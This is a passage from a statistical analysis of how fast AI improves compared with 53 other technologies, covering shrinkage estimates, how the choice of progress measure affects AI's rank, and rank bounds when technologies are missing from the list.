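When the comparison group is the five fast technologies, AI stays first, but its lead over DNA sequencing drops from 0.20 to 0.04. When the group is all 53 technologies, whose average rate is about 0.11, AI falls to fourth. Hard disks and transistors overtake it because shrinkage changes their rates less, as their records are long and steady.

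Neither the full set of 53 technologies nor the fast five is clearly the right group to shrink towards. The formula works best when the true rates follow a bell curve, but the 53 form a large slow cluster and a small fast one, so shrinking towards all of them probably pulls the fast technologies down too far. Shrinking towards the fast five assumes that AI belongs with them, which the ranking is partly supposed to test.

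Five technologies are also too few to determine how much to shrink the rates. With a variance of 0.033 among five measured rates, the variance of the population they came from could plausibly be anywhere from 0.012 to 0.28. AI's adjusted rate is 0.55 at the low end, where error accounts for all of the variation, and 0.94 at the high end. Leaving out DNA sequencing lowers AI's adjusted rate from 0.65 to 0.51, and allowing for autocorrelation instead lowers it to 0.56. The five are the fastest of 53, so their average is probably somewhat too high.

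The neighbourhood research that Mogstad and colleagues re-examined includes a similar adjustment. Along with noisy estimates for families that moved, it contains forecasts that combine those estimates with more precise ones for families that stayed. In most commuting zones, the estimates for families that stayed get at least 90% of the weight. Such an adjustment can improve predictions, but when the data are noisy, the result depends mainly on what the analyst chooses to combine them with.

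### Selection effects outside the intervals

All of these intervals describe only the random error for a given list of technologies and a given measure of AI. A different list or measure could also change AI's rank, and longer records wouldn't remove that uncertainty.

AI's rate of improvement depends partly on how one chooses to measure it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares transformers with an older design for language models, the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. For the largest training runs of 2017, the estimated saving is about 77-fold. The same invention can therefore add 2.1, 3.4 or 4.3 to the natural logarithm of efficiency, depending on the scale. The paper also shows that progress can look exponential or non-existent depending on which older algorithm is used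 for comparison.

The intervals also don't account for picking a favourable start date, publishing only the trends that rose smoothly, or leaving out some competing technologies.

Bounds can show how much these choices matter. The analyst sets an unknown quantity to its lowest and highest possible values, rather than estimating it, and reports both results. The rates above range from 0.09 to 4.1 depending on the AI measure, so AI's rank ranges from about fifteenth to first before allowing for random error.

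For missing technologies, the analyst can add the largest possible number of faster ones to the bottom of the rank interval. Suppose 100 technologies are missing, and AI's interval without them is first to sixth, as it is with autocorrelated shocks and the other rates held fixed:

| Share of the 100 missing technologies that could be faster than AI | Bounds on AI's rank |
|---|---|
| None | 1 to 6 |
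| Up to a tenth | 1 to 16 |
| Up to half | 1 to 56 |
| All | 1 to 106 |

At the low end of that interval, AI improves at 0.24 a year, and about 9% of the 53 recorded technologies improve faster. The second row is about right if the missing technologies are similar to the recorded ones, but the first row is closer if the missing ones are mostly abandoned projects that made little progress.

Without an assumption about the missing technologies, the bounds are too wide to be useful, but they show which assumption a narrower claim depends on. For example, if AI's true rate is 1.04 and the 53 recorded rates are correct, AI is in the top ten unless at least ten missing technologies improve faster than 1.04 a year.
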